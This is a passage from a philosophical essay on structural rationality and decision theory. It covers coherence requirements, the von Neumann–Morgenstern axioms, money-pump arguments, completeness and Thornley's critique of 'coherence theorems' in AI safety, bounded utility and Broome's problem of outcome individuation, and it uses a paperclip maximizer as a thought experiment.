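Kiesewetter and Errol Lord defend a reductive view, which explains structural irrationality in terms of reasons. On this view, a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational because, whatever the agent's situation, her reasons cannot support all of them. Worsnip calls this claim about reasons the Guarantee Hypothesis. For example, a person's evidence never sufficiently supports both a claim and its negation, so anyone who believes both has at least one belief she should not have. Brunero applies the idea to a man who believes he ought to exercise but does not intend to. If he has good evidence and ought to exercise, he should intend to, and if his doctor has forbidden it, he should give up the belief.

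The view still distinguishes structural from substantive irrationality. Talia, who counts grass and keeps a careful tally, fails to respond to her reasons, but her combination of attitudes does not guarantee a failure, because someone with different reasons could have the same attitudes without fault. The man who asks "So what?" no longer has a special question about coherence, because his incoherence guarantees that he is failing to respond to some reason.

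The difficulty is that people often pursue ends that their reasons permit but do not require. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you intend to go to the supermarket and believe, on good evidence, that you must get on your bike to do so, but you do not intend to get on your bike. Your intention to go is acceptable because your reasons permit the trip, and your belief is acceptable because the evidence supports it. Not intending to get on your bike is also acceptable, because your reasons do not require the trip, but the combination of all three is incoherent.

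Kolodny and Lord reply that adopting the end can change the agent's reasons. Before you decided to go to the supermarket, your reasons only permitted you to get on your bike, but now that you have decided, they require you to intend to get on it. This resembles the bootstrapping that made Jo's case troubling, although it is less alarming if it happens only when the end was already permissible.

Kiesewetter replies that an agent who keeps an intention she won't carry out ignores reasons of economy, because keeping it risks waste. This is plausible for most intentions, but it has to hold for all of them, including an idle one that takes no effort to keep and that the agent will soon forget.

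Degrees of confidence raise a similar problem. Suppose your evidence permits you to be either 60 or 61 per cent confident of rain, and so either 40 or 39 per cent confident of no rain. Then it permits 61 per cent confidence in rain, and it permits 40 per cent confidence in no rain, but you cannot coherently have both. A defender of the reductive view can deny that evidence ever permits more than one degree of confidence, or say that it permits only a less precise degree.

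Worsnip's own counterexamples include circular preferences. Alex prefers working on his book to volunteering at a shelter, volunteering to watching *The Sopranos*, and watching *The Sopranos* to working on his book. If these activities are too different to rank, his reasons may permit each preference. Kiesewetter doubts that our intuitions about such a case are firm enough to refute a theory. Preferences usually go with judgments about which option is better, and reasons arguably cannot support a circle of those judgments. He also points out that Worsnip is willing to give up intuitions about akrasia for the sake of a unified theory. The comparison is fair, but the supermarket case is a more serious problem for Kiesewetter, because failing to intend the means is a central example of structural irrationality. Way agrees with Worsnip that the Guarantee Hypothesis does not hold in general.

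Another way to explain coherence in terms of reasons is to treat incoherence as a further failure to respond to evidence. In Ted Poston's review of *Fitting Things Together*, Tom has evidence against his belief that he is Superman and evidence that his three beliefs about Superman cannot all be true. Poston treats Val's case the same way. Placing a high value on the certificate gives her evidence that it matters, and she also has evidence about how to get it, but she responds appropriately to neither.

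### Rational pressure

Fogal accepts that there are two kinds of rationality but thinks Worsnip describes the structural kind badly. He observes in *When Things Fail to Fit Together* that attitudes can avoid conflict without fitting together. His example is Tom and Tim's sister, Tam, who believes that she does not care about Superman, that Superman can fly and that Superman loves pasta. Tam's beliefs are consistent but largely unrelated, whereas Tim's belief that he can fly follows from his other two. Both siblings are coherent by Worsnip's test, which does not capture this difference.

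Fogal instead proposes a model of rational pressure. An agent's reasons generate substantive pressure, and its attitudes generate structural pressure. Both kinds vary in strength and can count for or against a further attitude. Intending an end and believing a means necessary generate strong structural pressure to intend the means, though other attitudes may generate pressure against it. An agent is structurally rational, roughly, when it has the attitudes that the balance of this pressure supports. Lacking an attitude generates no pressure. The maximizer's failure to intend to acquire wire therefore generates no pressure to give up its end, while its end and belief generate pressure to acquire wire.

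Worsnip objects that, on Fogal's model, structural and substantive rationality would conflict all the time. Todd, another brother, believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but has never considered whether he himself can fly. If he considers the question, structural rationality favours his believing that he can, which adds a second absurd belief to the first. Fogal accepts this result. He says that morality and self-interest also conflict regularly, so a dualist should not be surprised if the two kinds of rationality do too. He adds that when someone's initial attitudes are reasonable, structural pressure will often favour further reasonable attitudes, whereas the wide-scope requirement does not favour any particular attitude.

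Fogal takes no position on whether structural pressure gives anyone a reason. If it does not, the model describes how attitudes support and oppose one another, but the man who asks "So what?" still has no answer. The model also makes the maximizer look unusually coherent. The maximizer's end and its beliefs about the means positively support its intentions to acquire wire and build machinery, rather than merely being consistent with them. Any structural pressure against the end would have to come from another of the maximizer's attitudes.

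### Arguments from coherence against an end

To criticize an end as incoherent, a critic has to show that it conflicts with something else in the agent's mind and that the agent has a reason to avoid the conflict. Without such a reason, an agent that notices the conflict can ignore it. The proposed reasons are also of limited use against the paperclip maximizer. Coherence would help it make paperclips, since it would waste less wire on plans it would not complete, but a reason that comes from wanting paperclips will seldom favour giving up that end. If Southwood or Worsnip is right, the machine has a basic reason to avoid incoherent combinations of attitudes or to exclude them from its deliberation, but neither reason favours dropping one attitude rather than another.

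The reductive view provides a firmer reason, but that reason does not come from coherence. Suppose a maximizer believes it ought to stop making paperclips but does not intend to stop. If the Guarantee Hypothesis is true, either the belief or the lack of an intention goes against its reasons. If its evidence reveals conclusive reasons to stop, those reasons apply equally to a coherent maximizer that has the same evidence but never formed the belief. If there are no such reasons, the first maximizer should give up the belief, and it can then go on making paperclips without incoherence.

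Which ends the reductive view rules out depends on where reasons come from. If valuing something is evidence that it matters, as Poston suggests in Val's case, a machine that values only paperclips has some evidence that paperclips matter. To rule out the machine's end, a critic needs reasons that do not depend on what it already values and that outweigh the support its valuing provides.

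## What the axioms of decision theory require of preferences

Means-end coherence concerns one end and the means to it. Decision theory applies a stricter standard to all of an agent's preferences at once, including its preferences between gambles. Darwall thought that violating either standard shows nothing about what an agent has reason to do. But a stricter standard forbids more combinations of attitudes, and it might rule out some ends.

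### The axioms and the theorem

A prospect is an assignment of probabilities to possible outcomes. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y. If X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, the agent prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is indifferent, written X ∼ Y. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The four standard axioms apply to all prospects X, Y and Z:

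- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent can rank any two prospects, if only as equals.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z. Adding the same chance of the same third prospect to both sides does not disturb a preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A small enough chance of the worst prospect is worth taking for the best, and a small enough chance of the best is not worth risking the worst.

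John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that, for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ u(o)X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)Y(o),

where X(o) is the probability that X gives to outcome o. Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

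An agent's utilities are derived from its attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent prefers a world of flourishing people to the world as it is, and the world as it is to a world that contains only paperclips. We can assign utility 1 to the best of these and 0 to the worst. If the agent is indifferent between the world as it is and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best and a 60 per cent chance of the worst, the world as it is has utility 0.4. Any other scale that puts the world as it is 40 per cent of the way from the worst to the best would work equally well, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

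Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that can be restated in paperclips. The first is between a million clips for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of none. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. When the prizes are money, many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first implies that 0.11u(1 million) is greater than 0.10u(5 million) + 0.01u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller.

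The theorem proves that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they can be represented in this way. It does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, or that an agent who does so calculates utilities. Justifying the axioms as requirements takes a separate argument, and the best-known one rests on money pumps.

### Pumping money out of a cycle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an example from 1955. An academic is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, since the pay is much better. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, since it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one, so her preferences are cyclic. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, from full to assistant, from assistant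 to associate, and from associate back to full. She now has her original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

This version works only if she does not look ahead. If she knows that exactly these three exchanges are coming, she can predict that she would accept the last one. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with the full professorship but $60 poorer, and she would rather stop at the assistant professorship. So she stops there, having paid $20 for something she prefers to her original offer.

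A rearranged set of offers defeats foresight as well. In the "Upfront Money Pump" of *Money-Pump Arguments*, adapted to the dean's office, the dean makes his offers in this order:

1. She can keep the full professorship for $20 and end the meeting.
2. If she refuses, she can have the associate professorship.
3. If she refuses that too, she can choose between the assistant and the full professorship, free of charge.

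At the third stage she would choose the assistant professorship. Refusing at the second stage would lead to that choice, so she would accept the associate professorship instead. Refusing at the first stage would therefore get her the associate professorship, and she prefers the full one even with $20 less. So she pays the $20 at the first stage, although she could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing the first two offers and then choosing it. Gustafsson also describes a longer sequence of offers in which such a person pays over a million dollars.

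Gustafsson takes a money-pump argument to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational if an otherwise rational agent with that pattern would, in some possible situation, give up something it values for what it could have kept for free, while knowing in advance every offer it would face. The situation need not be likely, and the loss need not be money. He notes that losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. To exploit a paperclip maximizer, someone would therefore have to take paperclips from it. But a machine that always prefers more clips has no cycle to exploit among definite numbers of clips, because a cycle would require some number to be greater than itself.

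An agent could also avoid exploitation by refusing to trade with the dean, or perhaps by redescribing the outcomes, but its preferences would still be circular. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, considers a newer version of the argument that is designed to avoid such objections because its choices do not unfold over time, and he argues that parallel objections apply to it. The money pump is therefore more persuasive as a way to expose a conflict among preferences than as a warning about exploitation.

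Similar arguments support the other axioms, with varying success. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, yet prefers a ticket that gives her coffee if a coin lands heads and cocoa if it lands tails to one that gives her tea on heads and cocoa on tails. This violates independence. She holds the coffee-or-cocoa ticket, and a seller offers to leave her alone if she pays him a penny. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer to exchange her coffee for tea, and she knows she will accept. Refusing to pay would therefore give her the same drinks as the tea-or-cocoa ticket, which she likes less, so she pays. She could have kept her original ticket for free by refusing both offers.

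For continuity, Gustafsson finds only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, violates the axiom if she would not accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. She would also pay a fixed price to remove a risk of death, however small. The seller is almost certain to gain something for nothing. But the buyer does get rid of the risk, and if she regards death as infinitely worse than going without a candy bar, the price may not seem foolish to her.

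### The dispute over completeness

Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, as do his arguments for independence and continuity in the forms that the theorem needs. If agents can rationally have incomplete preferences, most of Gustafsson's case for the axioms fails.

Incompleteness is easily mistaken for indifference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes them by whether a slight improvement to one option creates a preference for it. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first if a dollar is added to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. She then has a preferential gap between the two, which violates completeness. She will choose one if she has to, but that does not show that she ranks them as equals.

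Suppose she owns the egg. A dealer offers to trade her the album for it, and then to trade the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Since neither trade goes against her preferences, she might accept both and pay a dollar for her own egg. But she might also refuse one of them, so her preferences do not make the loss inevitable.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate sequence that is meant to force it. It relies on a rule of precaution: do not pass up an option if doing so might leave you with a slightly worse version of it and cannot leave you with anything you prefer. The dealer's offers, with the egg and album filled in, are as follows:

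1. Keep the egg for one dollar and stop, or continue.
2. Keep the egg for two dollars and stop, or continue.
3. Take the album and stop, or continue.
4. Take the album less a dollar, or keep the egg for free.

At the last stage she might choose either. Continuing past the third stage could therefore leave her with the album minus a dollar, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so precaution requires her to take the album there. At the second stage, then, she might choose either the egg for two dollars or the album. Continuing past the first stage could leave her paying two dollars for the egg, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg for one dollar. So she pays one dollar at the first stage for an egg she could have kept for free.

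Thornley replies that an agent can avoid all such losses by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it previously turned down. The egg's owner would not take the album less a dollar after turning down the album itself, nor pay two dollars after refusing to pay one. She ends up with the egg or the album and loses nothing. Thornley argues that if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can reason backwards from them, this policy never requires it to act against a preference and only settles choices that its preferences leave open.

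Gustafsson's argument depends on denying that rationality can require such a policy. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that can still be reached, so an option the agent has already turned down has no bearing on it. He extends the point to an agent who is certain how she will break future ties, arguing that her certainty does not matter because the case for precaution assumes nothing about her beliefs.

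Gustafsson asks whether incomplete preferences are irrational, whereas Thornley asks whether we should expect advanced artificial agents to have complete ones. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley traces the claim about coherence theorems to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro and finds no theorem that supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, which does, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, in which an agent accepts bets that guarantee a loss, constrain degrees of belief and not preferences.

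A critic answered in the comments on Thornley's post with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If the agent would never pay a positive total over a series of moves that returns it to its starting point, its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is much less than showing that an agent maximizes expected utility. The critic agreed that the example assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move, but thought Thornley was reading informal summaries of theorems too strictly. He thought the more important gap was that coherence arguments cannot show that an AI system will pursue goals at all.

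An agent can follow Thornley's policy without completing its preferences. After turning down the egg, the owner reliably chooses the album over the egg less a dollar, as she would if she preferred the album. But if she had been offered those two options without turning anything down first, she might have chosen either, so no fixed ranking of the two explains her choices. Thornley's policy seems sufficient reason to doubt that capable machines must have complete preferences. It does not settle whether incomplete preferences are rational, since an agent can avoid losses and still be open to criticism.

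Completeness would not favour any particular end even if rationality required it. The owner of the egg would have to rank it against the album, but she could put either first. She would not have to make every comparison in advance, since Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

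### Swapping people for paperclips

The axioms are content-neutral in a sense that can be proved. Take any preferences that satisfy all four of them, and let s be a permutation of the outcomes, a rule that replaces each outcome with an outcome so that every outcome is used exactly once. For any prospect X, let sX be the prospect in which each outcome of X has been replaced in this way and the probabilities are unchanged. Now define a second agent's preferences, marked with a prime, by the rule

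X ≿′ Y exactly when sX ≿ sY.

The second agent prefers X to Y exactly when the first prefers the relabelled X to the relabelled Y. The proof uses only the fact that relabelling a gamble gives the same result as relabelling its parts: s(pX + (1 − p)Z) = p(sX) + (1 − p)(sZ).

- Completeness. Since sX and sY are prospects, the first agent has sX ≿ sY or sY ≿ sX. The second therefore has X ≿′ Y or Y ≿′ X.
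- Transitivity. If X ≿′ Y and Y ≿′ Z, then sX ≿ sY and sY ≿ sZ. The first agent's preferences are transitive, so sX ≿ sZ, and hence X ≿′ Z.
- Independence. If X ≻′ Y, then sX ≻ sY. By the first agent's independence, p(sX) + (1 − p)(sZ) ≻ p(sY) + (1 − p)(sZ). These are the relabelled versions of pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z, so the second agent prefers the first of these gambles.
- Continuity. If X ≻′ Y ≻′ Z, then sX ≻ sY ≻ sZ, and there are probabilities p and q that satisfy the axiom for the first agent. The same p and q satisfy it for the second.

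If u represents the first agent's preferences, then u′(o) = u(s(o)) represents the second's. For example, suppose the first agent satisfies the axioms and gives utility 1 to a world of flourishing people, 0.4 to the world as it is and 0 to a world of nothing but paperclips. If s swaps the flourishing world with the paperclip world and leaves the world as it is unchanged, the second agent gives 1 to paperclips, 0.4 to the world as it is and 0 to flourishing people. The first agent is indifferent between keeping the world as it is and taking a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of flourishing people and a 60 per cent chance of paperclips, and the second is indifferent when those two outcomes are swapped. If either agent violated an axiom, the other would violate it too.

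So no condition that survives relabelling can permit the benefactor's preferences and rule out the paperclip maximizer's. A condition that did so would have to mention people or paperclips, or some feature that distinguishes them, such as the capacity to suffer. Such a condition might be true, but it would need its own argument, since the money pumps work just as well against either agent. Gustafsson acknowledges this kind of boundary when he claims that it seems irrational to care, for its own sake, about sticking to an earlier plan. He describes this claim as a departure from a purely formal theory, which places no such limits on what an agent may prefer.

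### How fast utility can grow

Coherence may nevertheless restrict the shape of a utility function. The simplest paperclip maximizer values clips linearly, so that u(n) = n and twice as many clips are always twice as good. Offer it a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, the machine gets 2ⁿ clips. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible result adds exactly one to the expected number of clips:

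(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

If the game paid nothing after toss n, it would be worth n clips. The full game is better than every such shortened version, so the machine prefers it to any finite number of clips. But every possible result of the game is a finite number of clips, so the machine prefers the game to anything it could win by playing.

As the theorem uses them, the four axioms cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so none of this violates them. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, still argue that something has gone wrong. In their example, Lin values money linearly and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays in dollars. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a second game, played with a different coin, if she makes a trip that costs $50. She sets out because she prefers the second ticket plus $50 to her own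 ticket. When she arrives, she learns that the second coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so the stranger's offer is now worth $116. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more than that to her, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have kept it whatever the second coin had shown, and she could have known this before she left.

Lin would avoid this if she looked ahead, but in a variant of the case, looking ahead leads her to pay $50 to avoid learning the result of her own ticket. She knows that, whatever the result, once she learned it she would pay $100 to exchange her ticket for the one that is still undecided.

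To exclude such preferences, Russell and Isaacs extend independence to gambles with infinitely many parts. Their axiom, Countable Independence, holds that if each part of one gamble is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, and the parts have the same probabilities, then the first gamble is at least as good overall. If some part with a positive probability is better, the whole is better. The St Petersburg gamble G cannot satisfy this axiom, for a reason that takes three steps:

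1. G is a mixture of its possible results, with probability 1/2 of 2 clips, 1/4 of 4 clips, and so on.
2. G is also a mixture of copies of itself, with probability 1/2 of G, 1/4 of G, and so on.
3. G is better than each of its possible results, so the second mixture must be better than the first. But both mixtures are G, and nothing is better than itself.

An agent that satisfies Countable Independence therefore cannot prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results. If the agent's preferences are also continuous, its utility function must be bounded, meaning that its utilities never rise above one fixed number or fall below another.

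Leonard Savage's system, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, leads to the same restriction. It requires the agent to compare every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including the St Petersburg gamble G. One of Savage's axioms implies that if a gamble is at least as good as every possible result of a second gamble, it is at least as good as the second gamble. Let G+ be G with the payoff for heads on the first toss raised from two clips to three. For the linear machine, G is better than every possible result of G+, so G must be at least as good as G+. But G+ never pays less than G and sometimes pays more, so G+ must be better, which is a contradiction. Peter Fishburn showed that Savage's axioms require bounded utility in general.

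A theory can keep linear utility and give up continuity instead. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns the St Petersburg gamble an infinite value, using a number system that extends the real numbers with infinite ones. A half chance of the gamble is then worth half as much as the gamble itself. This violates continuity because even a tiny chance of an infinite value outweighs any finite one. Russell and Isaacs had already raised a difficulty for theories of this type. If some sure outcome had the same infinite value as the gamble, it would be better than every amount the gamble could pay, and so better than the gamble, despite having the same value.

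Infinite differences in value do not by themselves conflict with Countable Independence. Russell and Isaacs allow an agent to treat any chance of visiting the aquarium as more important than any chance of visiting the park. A machine could care about paperclips first and about staples only to break ties, as long as its utility for each was bounded. The axiom excludes an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last relative to a fixed baseline.

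Bounded utility does not mean that an agent must at some point have enough paperclips. Let

u(n) = n/(n + k),

where n is the number of clips and k is any positive number. Since n is always less than n + k, the utility never reaches 1. But one more clip always increases it:

u(n + 1) − u(n) = k/((n + k)(n + k + 1)) > 0.

The machine always prefers more clips to fewer. The formula changes the machine's attitude to risk. With k = 1,000, a thousand clips have utility one half, so the machine would not exchange them for a gamble with an even chance of winning more clips or nothing, however large the prize. The linear machine would accept the gamble for any prize over two thousand clips. With k = 1, the St Petersburg gamble is worth a little more than three clips to the machine. With an enormous k, the machine behaves almost exactly like the linear one for numbers of clips much smaller than k.

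Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires utility to be bounded. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports Robert Aumann's argument for bounds. If utility had no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of getting it, which seemed very unreasonable to Aumann. Russell and Isaacs also quote Vann McGee, who objects that bounded utility would oblige us to trade a thousand years of happiness, if they began far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today. They are not sure what to think, and the objections to bounded utility that move them most concern saving large numbers of people from harm.

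Countable Independence is as content-neutral as the original axioms, because relabelling the outcomes of an infinite mixture also gives the same result as relabelling the outcomes of each part and then mixing them. If the axiom is a requirement of rationality, an agent that values saved lives linearly and without limit is irrational in the same way as the linear paperclip maximizer. Either agent could adopt the bounded utility function n/(n + k) and still prefer more lives or paperclips to fewer.

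## Why the axioms depend on how outcomes are described

The relabelling proof starts from a list of outcomes, and the axioms do not determine what goes on that list. John Broome argues that this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks consistency is the only limit rationality puts on preferences. If an agent may describe outcomes however it likes, it can make any choices consistent.

His target is a view named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who claimed that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. Humeans in this sense hold that no preference is irrational on its own. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who stop there, from moderate Humeans, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Moderate Humeans accept transitivity and other axioms of decision theory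 as requirements. They also accept a constraint on means: if you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and have no preference between the actions apart from their results, it is irrational to prefer the second action.

### Maurice's holiday

In Broome's example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, so his preferences run in a circle.

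Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, and he does not want to be a coward. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly, and turning down Rome would not be cowardly either, because visiting Rome takes no courage. He concludes that "staying at home" covers two different outcomes: Hᵣ, staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and Hₘ, staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering.

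| Choice | With three outcomes (H, R, M) | With four outcomes (Hᵣ, Hₘ, R, M) |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | H ≻ R | Hᵣ ≻ R |
| Rome or mountaineering | R ≻ M | R ≻ M |
| Mountaineering or home | M ≻ H | M ≻ Hₘ |

The middle column begins and ends with H, so the preferences form a cycle. The last column gives the ranking Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ, which has no cycle because Hᵣ and Hₘ are different outcomes. Maurice would make the same choices under either description.

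Redescriptions like this are often reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers her guest a choice of two desserts and will eat whichever he leaves. He takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but he takes the small apple over the big one out of politeness. It would be silly to accuse him of intransitivity, since he cares about manners as well as which fruit he eats.

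Redescribing the outcomes can also reconcile the choices in Allais's example with independence. Winning nothing may feel worse to someone who turned down a certain million. Suppose that five million has utility 1, one million has 0.9, and winning nothing has −1 after turning down a certain million and 0 otherwise. In the first choice, the certain million is worth 0.9 and the gamble 0.891. In the second, the chance of five million is worth 0.1 and the chance of one million 0.099. Someone with these utilities maximizes expected utility by making both popular choices.

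### When any difference counts

Other redescriptions look like excuses. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. Herb hates buying Fiat shares when he could buy Volkswagen, and hates buying Volkswagen when he could buy Renault, but he likes buying Fiat when he could buy Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If he may count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, his cycle disappears, as Maurice's did.

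This works for any pattern of choices between two options. Let (x, y) be the outcome of getting x when the only alternative is y. A choice between x and y is then a choice between the outcomes (x, y) and (y, x), and neither appears in any other choice. An outcome gets utility 1 if the agent would choose it and 0 if the agent would reject it, and both outcomes get 1 if the agent is indifferent. These numbers fit every choice the agent makes, and a ranking by numbers is always transitive. With three options, for example, there are six outcomes and three choices, and no two choices share an outcome, so the choices cannot form a cycle.

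So if any difference can distinguish outcomes, transitivity forbids no pattern of choice. The money pump argument does not change this. Suppose Maurice pays to exchange home for mountaineering, mountaineering for Rome, and Rome for home. He ends up at home with less money, but he can say that he paid to avoid being a coward. As Filipović points out, the money pump shows a loss only if we have already decided to describe the outcomes as exchangeable goods.

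### Broome's remedy

Broome suggests two ways to restore the force of transitivity. Both rely on what he calls a "justifier", a difference between two outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ by a justifier. The second is to allow any distinction, however fine, but require indifference between outcomes that do not differ by a justifier. Broome regards the two as essentially the same condition.

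Suppose the alternative on offer is not a justifier in Herb's case. Under the rule about counting outcomes, he has only one Fiat outcome, and his preferences are cyclic. Under the requirement of indifference, he has two Fiat outcomes but must value them equally. He prefers Fiat-rather-than-Renault to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat-rather-than-Volkswagen, so transitivity requires him to prefer the first Fiat outcome to the second. He therefore cannot keep these preferences and satisfy both transitivity and the requirement of indifference. Maurice may be able to keep his and satisfy both, because he has a justifier if refusing the mountains really is cowardly.

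The relabelling argument shows that requirements of indifference are not content-neutral. They forbid a preference between two particular outcomes, whatever else the agent prefers. Suppose rationality requires indifference between a and b, but not between a and c. An agent that gives a and b utility 1 and c utility 0 complies. If we swap b and c, we get an agent that gives a and c utility 1 and b utility 0. Its preferences have the same structure and satisfy the same axioms, but it violates the requirement.

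A Humean cannot accept such a requirement, because she holds that no preference is irrational on its own. Broome, as quoted by Mamou, concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Anyone who adopts the remedy has to say which differences are justifiers. Broome's answer is that a fact about an outcome can justify distinguishing it if the fact makes the outcome better or worse. Filipović tests this with a second version of Maurice, who is not worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is hard to say whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably care about it, which is what Broome's standard was supposed to settle. If Maurice's feeling does count, anyone who uses the standard also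 has to explain why Herb's hatred does not.

According to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez objects that decision theory cannot guide action if it is about which outcomes are better rather than which ones the agent prefers. This may be too strong, since people often judge that one outcome is better than another. But an agent with mistaken views about what is good could follow Broome's rule as carefully as possible and still describe its outcomes wrongly.

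### Letting the agent draw the distinctions

In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) tries to save moderate Humeanism by letting the agent's own preferences determine which distinctions count. Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs, but he could face only three of them as choices. He could never choose between Hᵣ and mountaineering, for example, because if mountaineering were available, staying at home would be Hₘ. But he can imagine the two outcomes and ask himself which he would prefer. Since he prefers Hᵣ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering. If he would rather go mountaineering even when staying at home would not be cowardly, his preferences are intransitive after all.

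Dreier calls such preferences non-practical and uses them to answer the argument that transitivity is empty. Assigning 1 to chosen outcomes and 0 to rejected ones shows that some transitive ranking fits the agent's choices, but not that the agent has that ranking. If Maurice had never noticed the circle, or did not care how staying at home relates to the alternative, Dreier would call him irrational.

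Dreier's reply requires preferences to include attitudes that people can discover only by imagination. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, instead adopts a definition common among economists, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given the choice. Nobody could have a choice between Hᵣ and mountaineering, so the comparison makes no sense on that definition.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test can check for the wrong preference. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. Yet she prefers home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem reasonable, but nothing in her story suggests that she prefers Hᵣ to mountaineering. The natural response is to apply the test to the distinction she draws, between Rome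 when home is the alternative and Rome when the mountains are. Mamou replies that agents would then have to make a great many impractical comparisons to show that they are rational. That burden seems less serious if, as Gustafsson holds, a preference can be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, because an agent can have the disposition without making the comparison.

Herb is a bigger problem for the Humean because, as Filipović points out, Herb's feelings could easily supply all the non-practical preferences he needs without making his reasoning any less circular. The Humean has a partial answer. If Herb cares only about returns, and expects each company's shares to earn the same whatever the alternative, then either all three investments have the same expected return or at least one of his preferences is for a lower return. A preference for the lower return violates the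 constraint on means, so the Humean can criticize it without appealing to transitivity. If Herb instead hates certain comparisons for their own sake, he cares about more than returns, and his preferences are still bizarre but less clearly inconsistent.

According to Mamou, Pettit (1991) holds in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* that people want outcomes because of their properties. An evening at the cinema might attract John because he wants to see a film and repel him because it would disappoint his mother. Decision theory starts from attitudes to outcomes, so it needs ordinary psychology to determine when two outcomes are the same. Maurice's two ways of staying at home would count as different because one is cowardly, and that property matters to him.

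Dietrich and List (2013) develop a similar idea formally in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. They represent a person's motives as a set of propositions, such as "there is food available", and add a ranking of combinations of those propositions. She prefers one alternative to another exactly when the combination true of the first ranks above the combination true of the second, so she is indifferent between alternatives with the same combination. A Humean can accept this requirement of indifference because it depends on what the agent cares about, not on what is worth caring about.

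The same feature makes the requirement weak. Being on offer beside Volkswagen is a property of Fiat shares, and Herb cares about it. Filipović argues that such standards will always be too permissive, because the agent's interests determine both how it divides up the outcomes and how it ranks them. Dietrich and List also allow normative reasons to replace motives in their theory, which could then express a standard much closer to Broome's.

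### Leaving the description to something else

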